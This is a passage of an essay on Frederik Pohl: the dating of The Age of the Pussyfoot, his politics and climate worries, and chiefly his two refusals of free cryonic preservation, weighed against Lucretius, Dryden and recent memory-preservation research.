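Some people call it a 1966 novel and others a 1969 one because the serial and the hardcover came out years apart. Menrva Books lists the last instalment in the February 1966 *Galaxy*, and Author Wars' *The Age of the Pussyfoot* records the disagreement about the hardcover's date. Newspapers were reviewing the hardcover in February 1969, so it probably came out that winter. The afterword is presumably the note that Author Wars dates to 1968, which would put Pohl's deadline in 2018. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and smartphones were widespread by 2015, so the device arrived in time even counting from the first instalment.

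But Pohl was talking about the novel's whole world, not only its telephone. In that world doctors routinely revive the frozen dead, people buy licences to hunt one another, and colonists live on Mars. None of this had happened by 2018. The joymaker is famous because readers picked it out once they had phones to compare it with, and Pohl's warning about lucky hits applies to it. Still, it was a better guess than most, because he started from a real machine and thought about what ordinary people would do with a small version of it.

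No blog post by Pohl on machine intelligence has turned up, which is no evidence of what he thought about it.

### Elections and the environment

If the future depends on who makes the decisions, elections matter more than forecasts, and Pohl had a long history in politics. As a teenager he spent four years in the Young Communist League, but he started to drift away in 1939, when it switched from opposing the Nazis to demanding that America stay out of the war. He told Vice that he had been a Democrat all his adult life. He was so disgusted with Richard Nixon that he became a Democratic county committeeman, which he called the lowest elected office in America. His wife ran unsuccessfully for Congress in 1996.

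By 2012 the environment had replaced nuclear war as Pohl's main worry. He told Gizmodo's writer that he was "tentatively hopeful", but that a Republican victory in November would mean ignoring the problem until there were real catastrophes and permanent damage. If the Republicans lost, he saw some hope of eventually reaching the utopia in his letter. The writer's editors did not want to publish this so close to the election. Barack Obama won, and the remarks appeared only after Pohl died ten months later.

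In 2012 Pohl again offered two futures, as he had in his 1987 letter, but the disaster was now climate change rather than war, and an election was supposed to decide between them. An outcome somewhere in between was at least as likely this time, since one American election could neither save the climate nor guarantee its ruin. Pohl had become more careful, however. In 1987 he wrote as if utopia would follow automatically once the world avoided war, while in 2012 he promised only "some hope".

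Pohl and Asimov had already written a book about the environment, *Our Angry Earth*. In an interview not long before his death, excerpted in University of Illinois Press' *Five quotes from Frederik Pohl*, he was gloomier about what writers could do. He said science fiction gives useful warnings "which no one pays any attention to". His catalogue of futures had always depended on people choosing from it, and he thought almost nobody had acted on the environment in fifty years. He included himself in this criticism. He had visited every continent but Antarctica, most of them several times, and he knew how much carbon those flights had put into the air.

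## Why Pohl refused to be frozen

In the 1960s, around the time he wrote *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, Pohl went on radio and television to argue that doctors might one day revive people whose bodies or brains had been kept at very low temperature after death, a practice called cryonics. The cryonics activist Mike Darwin offered to have him frozen for free, and asked again 32 years later. Pohl declined both times, and the second time he gave his reasons on the blog.

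### Ettinger's idea

Robert Ettinger (1918–2011), a physics lecturer in Michigan, grew up reading the same magazines as Pohl. Lepore reports in *The Iceman* that he dated his interest in immortality to 1931, when he read "The Jameson Satellite" in *Amazing Stories*. In the story, a scientist's corpse is sent into orbit, where the cold preserves it until a race of cyborgs revives him. During the war, a German mortar round shredded Ettinger's legs, and surgeons saved them with experimental bone grafts. According to The Week's *Robert Ettinger, 1918–2011* (2011), the experience persuaded him that medicine might eventually fix anything.

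Ettinger proposed freezing the dead in liquid nitrogen. At −196 °C, decay practically stops, so a body can be kept for centuries. By then, doctors may be able to cure whatever killed the patient and repair the damage from freezing. Nobody has to know today how they will do it. Ettinger circulated a first version of his book, *The Prospect of Immortality*, in 1962. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Ettinger, Robert C W* lists a shortened version in the June 1963 issue of *Worlds of Tomorrow*, a magazine Pohl had just founded. Doubleday published the full book a year later.

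Pohl soon argued for the idea himself. In *Playboy* in June 1964, he wrote that if freezing worked at all, it would work indefinitely, because nobody would ever reach a point where they had to die for good. He wasn't worried about boredom, and imagined spending a decade on the Great Barrier Reef and a year composing motets. In 1983, the cryonics organisation Alcor reprinted the passage in its newsletter, *Cryonics*, with an article by Darwin, who credited Pohl with hundreds of broadcasts on the subject.

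The physicist Gerald Feinberg made a similar case to the readers of *Physics Today* in 1966. McCray's *Physics at the Frozen Fringe* compares it to Pascal's wager, because revival may be unlikely, but the gain would be enormous and you lose very little if the experiment fails. Feinberg died in 1992 and was not frozen. Pohl had noticed how few people chose to be. In his author's note to *The Age of the Pussyfoot*, he suggested that people have heard so often that they must die that they can't accept an offer of immortality without proof. "Demonstrate that it works one time," he wrote, and everyone would grab for it.

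### The dinner in Louisville

Darwin belonged to a small cryonics group in Indianapolis that later became part of Alcor. In 1978 its board decided to freeze a celebrity for free in exchange for publicity. The members first thought of Robert Heinlein, who had written a novel about suspended animation, but they had trouble reaching him. Pohl also seemed a better prospect. In his memoir, published that year, he had said cryonics might work and explained why he hadn't signed up. One reason was money, since he did not want to live less well now for a gamble on living later.

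In his 1983 article for Alcor, Darwin placed the offer on 1 September 1979 at the North American Science Fiction Convention in Louisville, where Pohl was guest of honour. He later dated it to 1978 in *Three Strikes and You're Out!*, an essay on his own website. The 1979 date is right, because fans hold the North American convention only when Worldcon is overseas, and Worldcon was in Phoenix in 1978 and in Brighton in 1979.

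Over dinner Pohl told stories about the early days of "Ettinger's idea" and said he still thought it basically sound. Back at the hotel the group showed him slides of its equipment and offered to freeze him if he wrote a short statement of support and let it use his name afterward. It would leave his family out of the publicity unless they volunteered. Pohl was speechless for a moment. Then, as Darwin remembered it, he said that nobody had ever offered a higher price for anything a human being could give, and admitted that his old excuses no longer applied. He asked for time to think and never answered the group's two letters.

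Darwin concluded that money had not been the real obstacle for Pohl or for most people. A readers' poll gave him some support, since 13 of the 41 people in it who had signed up for freezing earned less than $15,000 a year. But a free place is only worth having if the organisation lasts. The newsletter issue that carried Darwin's article also described how he and a few friends had managed to raise enough money to keep two people frozen after their son died without providing for their upkeep. Pohl had been getting the newsletter free for two years, but he never gave the risk of the organisation failing as a reason for refusing, though it would have been a good one.

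### "Declining Immortality Twice"

Ettinger died on 23 July 2011, aged 92, and the Cryonics Institute, which he had founded, froze him. In his tribute on the blog, Pohl wrote that Ettinger had sent him one more letter "good-naturedly urging me to change my mind".

Darwin replied to that last sentence in a comment on 2 August. He wrote that death was much more likely to be the end for Pohl than for Ettinger, who now faced either oblivion or an astonishing future, while a man who dies in the ordinary way faces only oblivion. Ettinger, he added, had kept asking almost until his last breath. In that future Pohl would have a friend waiting for him and work to do, since people will always need storytellers. The comment is moving, and it would be hard for Pohl to refuse without seeming to let down a dead friend.

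Pohl refused on 9 September, in a short post on The Way the Future Blogs (2011). Darwin had not said who would pay, but Pohl assumed the offer was still free. He said he was grateful in the same way he was grateful to people who said they would pray for him. Then he quoted sixteen lines from John Dryden's seventeenth-century version of the Roman poet Lucretius and thanked Darwin again. Above the post is a photograph of Chicago under snow, which Zeldes probably chose as a joke.

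The poem begins with the claim that death can't hurt anyone: "We shall not feel, because we shall not be." That may comfort a man of 91, but if it were a good reason to refuse cryonics, it would also be a good reason to refuse life-saving medical treatment. Max More, who was then running Alcor, asked in the comments whether a critic of cryonics would turn down a life-saving drug or operation. Someone who dies for lack of an operation doesn't feel the loss either, but people still have reason to want the operation because they would otherwise miss years of life.

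More was replying to a reader named Jay Borcherding, who had taken Pohl's side. Borcherding saw cryonics as a mix of vanity, egotism, fear and greed. He could just about see it as fair for a young person with one incurable disease, but not for someone of Pohl's age, and he found it "more dignified and wise" to decline. Pohl did not make this argument about fairness. Borcherding also objected to the electricity used. More answered that the cold comes from liquid nitrogen, which staff top up as it boils away. Making the nitrogen takes power, but not much per person. Alcor's *Cryonics* (2011) puts the yearly bill at about $50,000 for 107 patients, most of whom had chosen to preserve only the head or brain.

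Pohl said that the last six lines of the poem "say it all". In them, Dryden imagines that chance brings every atom of your body back into its old place and sets it living again. You would gain nothing, he wrote, because "The new-made man would be another thing." If that is true, the wager fails. A 1% chance of a thousand more years is worth ten years on average, but only if Pohl is the one who wakes up. If somebody else does, Pohl gains no years, however likely revival is.

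### Would it have been Pohl?

Gregory Benford, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, replied in one line that a revived frozen self *would* be Pohl. He gave no reasons, and as a long-standing Alcor member he had a stake in being right. They disagreed about personal identity, or what makes a later person the same person as an earlier one.

Another reader, Denis Drew, recalled the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that the brain replaces half of certain atoms within two weeks. (Drew wrote that the atoms were sulphur, but Feynman was discussing phosphorus in rats.) People survive this replacement, so a person doesn't need to keep the same atoms to remain the same person. If Lucretius is right, having the same atoms in the same order is not enough either.

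In book 3 of *On the Nature of Things*, Lucretius argues that a reassembled body would be nothing to us because our memory would have been interrupted. He adds that over endless past time our atoms have probably fallen into this same order before, and nobody remembers those earlier lives or cares about them. Dryden gives the reason in the couplet after the point where Pohl stopped quoting: "When once an interrupting pause is made, / That individual being is decay'd." Lucretius wrote only that the new life would not concern us. Dryden added the line about "another thing", on which Pohl's refusal rests.

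Lucretius was imagining a body that had rotted, scattered and come together again by luck. Cryonics is meant to prevent the scattering, and with it the loss of whatever physically holds the memories. Luke Parrish pressed this point in the comments, asking whether Lucretius would say that a patient whom doctors had cooled and reawakened, with the same memories and personality, was a different person. He also asked why Lucretius supposed he was the same person when he got out of bed in the morning.

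A little later in book 3, Lucretius explains why people wake from sleep but not from death. In sleep, he says, the atoms of the mind don't stray far from the movements that produce sensation, so a man can collect himself when he wakes. Death scatters them much more widely, and no one wakes after what he calls the cold pause of life. By his test, a brain that keeps its structure in liquid nitrogen is in some ways closer to a sleeping brain than to a dead one.

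Surgery offers a stronger comparison. In some heart operations, surgeons cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation, and the brain's electrical activity stops too. The patients wake up with their long-term memories. So a complete pause in brain activity doesn't end a person, unless we are willing to say that these patients die and different people wake up. But the pause usually lasts less than an hour, and the cooling is nowhere near enough to turn the brain solid. Parrish's example therefore shows that Pohl's argument needed more than the pause itself, but it doesn't show that a brain would survive freezing.

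What follows depends on what wakes up, and on whether memory or the living body makes someone the same person:

| What wakes up | If memory makes the person | If the living body does |
|---|---|---|
| Pohl's own brain, memories intact | Pohl | Pohl |
| Pohl's own brain, memories gone | Someone else | Pohl, with total amnesia |
| A computer copy of his memories | Pohl, if there is only one copy | Someone else |

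If cryonics works as Ettinger intended, Benford is right on either view, and Dryden's line is false of the man who wakes. Clinics freeze human embryos for years, and few people think that thawing one produces a different embryo. This is a reply to a defender of the body view who might object that a frozen body has stopped living. If the memories are gone, Pohl's answer is good, at least for anyone who agrees with Lucretius about memory. If nobody wakes, Pohl has missed nothing by refusing.

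The computer copy is the hardest case because an engineer who can run one copy can run two, and they would soon be living different lives, so they can't both be Pohl. According to the editor of Alcor's magazine, Ettinger himself spent a good deal of time in his last years arguing against people who hoped to upload their minds. Pohl was more relaxed about the idea in his fiction. In the Heechee novels, which began with *Gateway*, his narrator dies and carries on telling the story as a mind stored in a machine.

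### What a preserved brain keeps

Pohl had no good way of knowing whether freezing would keep his memories. The evidence is better now, though it is still indirect.

*What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists in the second half of 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical traces of memory, and the other 279 had contributed abstracts to a computational neuroscience conference. Most (70.5%) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and in the strength of those connections. That is encouraging for cryonics, because the brain's structure can outlast its activity. Fewer, 45.6%, thought anyone could even in principle read a particular memory from a complete static picture of a brain, and 32.1% disagreed.

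The researchers then asked about a brain preserved with aldehydes, chemicals related to formaldehyde, and then cooled. They asked how likely it was that, if the procedure had gone perfectly, the brain still held enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so the median mostly hides a disagreement. The memory specialists gave lower estimates than the others, 30% against 50%, but there were so few of them that the difference could be due to chance.

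Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group replied, and Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to preserving people. But the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory, so it probably did not attract cryonics enthusiasts in particular.

The 41% is the chance of saving *some* memories, which is much less than saving Pohl. No one can warm up a chemically fixed brain and restart it. It would more likely serve as a plan for a computer model, which raises the problem of copies again. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether such a model could reproduce the original's memories and behaviour, and the median estimate was 40%.

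Real cases are also messier than the one in the survey. Brains deteriorate once blood stops flowing, and cryonics teams often arrive late. In 2012, Darwin made a rough count of Alcor's cases, though his data lacked about twenty patients. He estimated that about a third had gone a long time without blood flow, and that this might have been avoidable.

Ettinger wanted to revive the brain itself, and for a long time the prospects looked dismal. In Lepore's summary of the scientific consensus, defrosting a frozen corpse gets you mush. A large part of the problem is that ice destroys connections between neurons. The alternative is vitrification, which replaces much of the water in the tissue with a kind of antifreeze so that the tissue sets like glass, without ice crystals.

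*Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (German, Akdaş and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on slices of mouse hippocampus, a part of the brain essential for forming memories. The team cooled the slices, which were about a third of a millimetre thick, to −196 °C, kept them cold for up to a week, then rewarmed them and washed out the antifreeze. The neurons worked again, and their connections grew stronger after a burst of stimulation, a change neuroscientists widely regard as a basis of learning. In one well-studied pathway, the response rose to 138% of its starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices, a difference that was not statistically significant.

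So thin slices, at least, don't turn to mush. But German and colleagues tested whether the tissue could still change in the way learning requires, not whether the mouse's old memories were still there. A human brain is also much thicker than a slice, and the antifreeze is poisonous if it stays in too long. *Biostasis*, a 2024 research roadmap, forecast that well-preserved structure would come before working whole brains. Pohl died in hospital at 93, so his chance of keeping his memories was surely lower than the survey's 41%, though nobody can say it was zero.

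### Alone among strangers

Pohl had an older reason, which would stand even if every memory survived. In the 1978 memoir he wrote that what made his life desirable was "the network of relationships" and the endless projects he was always involved in. If these stopped and started again at some future time, he wrote, they would no longer be the same. This objection was about his relationships and projects, not his identity, so he could have agreed with Benford that the man who woke would be Pohl and still not have wanted to be frozen.

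Ettinger took this as a fear of loneliness, and it annoyed him. Darwin recalled a dinner in Michigan at which Ettinger, usually a reserved man, briefly lost his temper. In Darwin's paraphrase, Ettinger asked whether Pohl didn't think that he and a hundred or so others of their generation would be there. If Pohl was so worried about being lonely, Ettinger asked, why didn't he come along and keep them company? The memoir reads more like a statement of what Pohl cared about than an expression of fear. But Ettinger had a point, because everyone who stays behind for lack of company makes the future a little lonelier for the next person who is deciding.

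Darwin eventually found an explanation in the work of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived the Nazi camps. In Darwin's reading, some people draw their identity from their roles among other people, such as husband or lawyer, while others have a sense of self that doesn't depend on anyone else. Darwin thought most cryonicists were the second sort. This fits what Pohl wrote, but it hardly shows he was mistaken.

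Darwin had made a better reply in 1983, when he compared revival to leaving home. Emigrants lose most of their relationships and projects and usually find new ones, and Pohl was good at new projects, having started a blog at 89. But emigrants can write to the people they left behind, and a revived person could not. Ettinger could look forward to seeing his family, because the Cryonics Institute had already frozen his mother and both his wives. Darwin's plea did not mention Pohl's wife or children.
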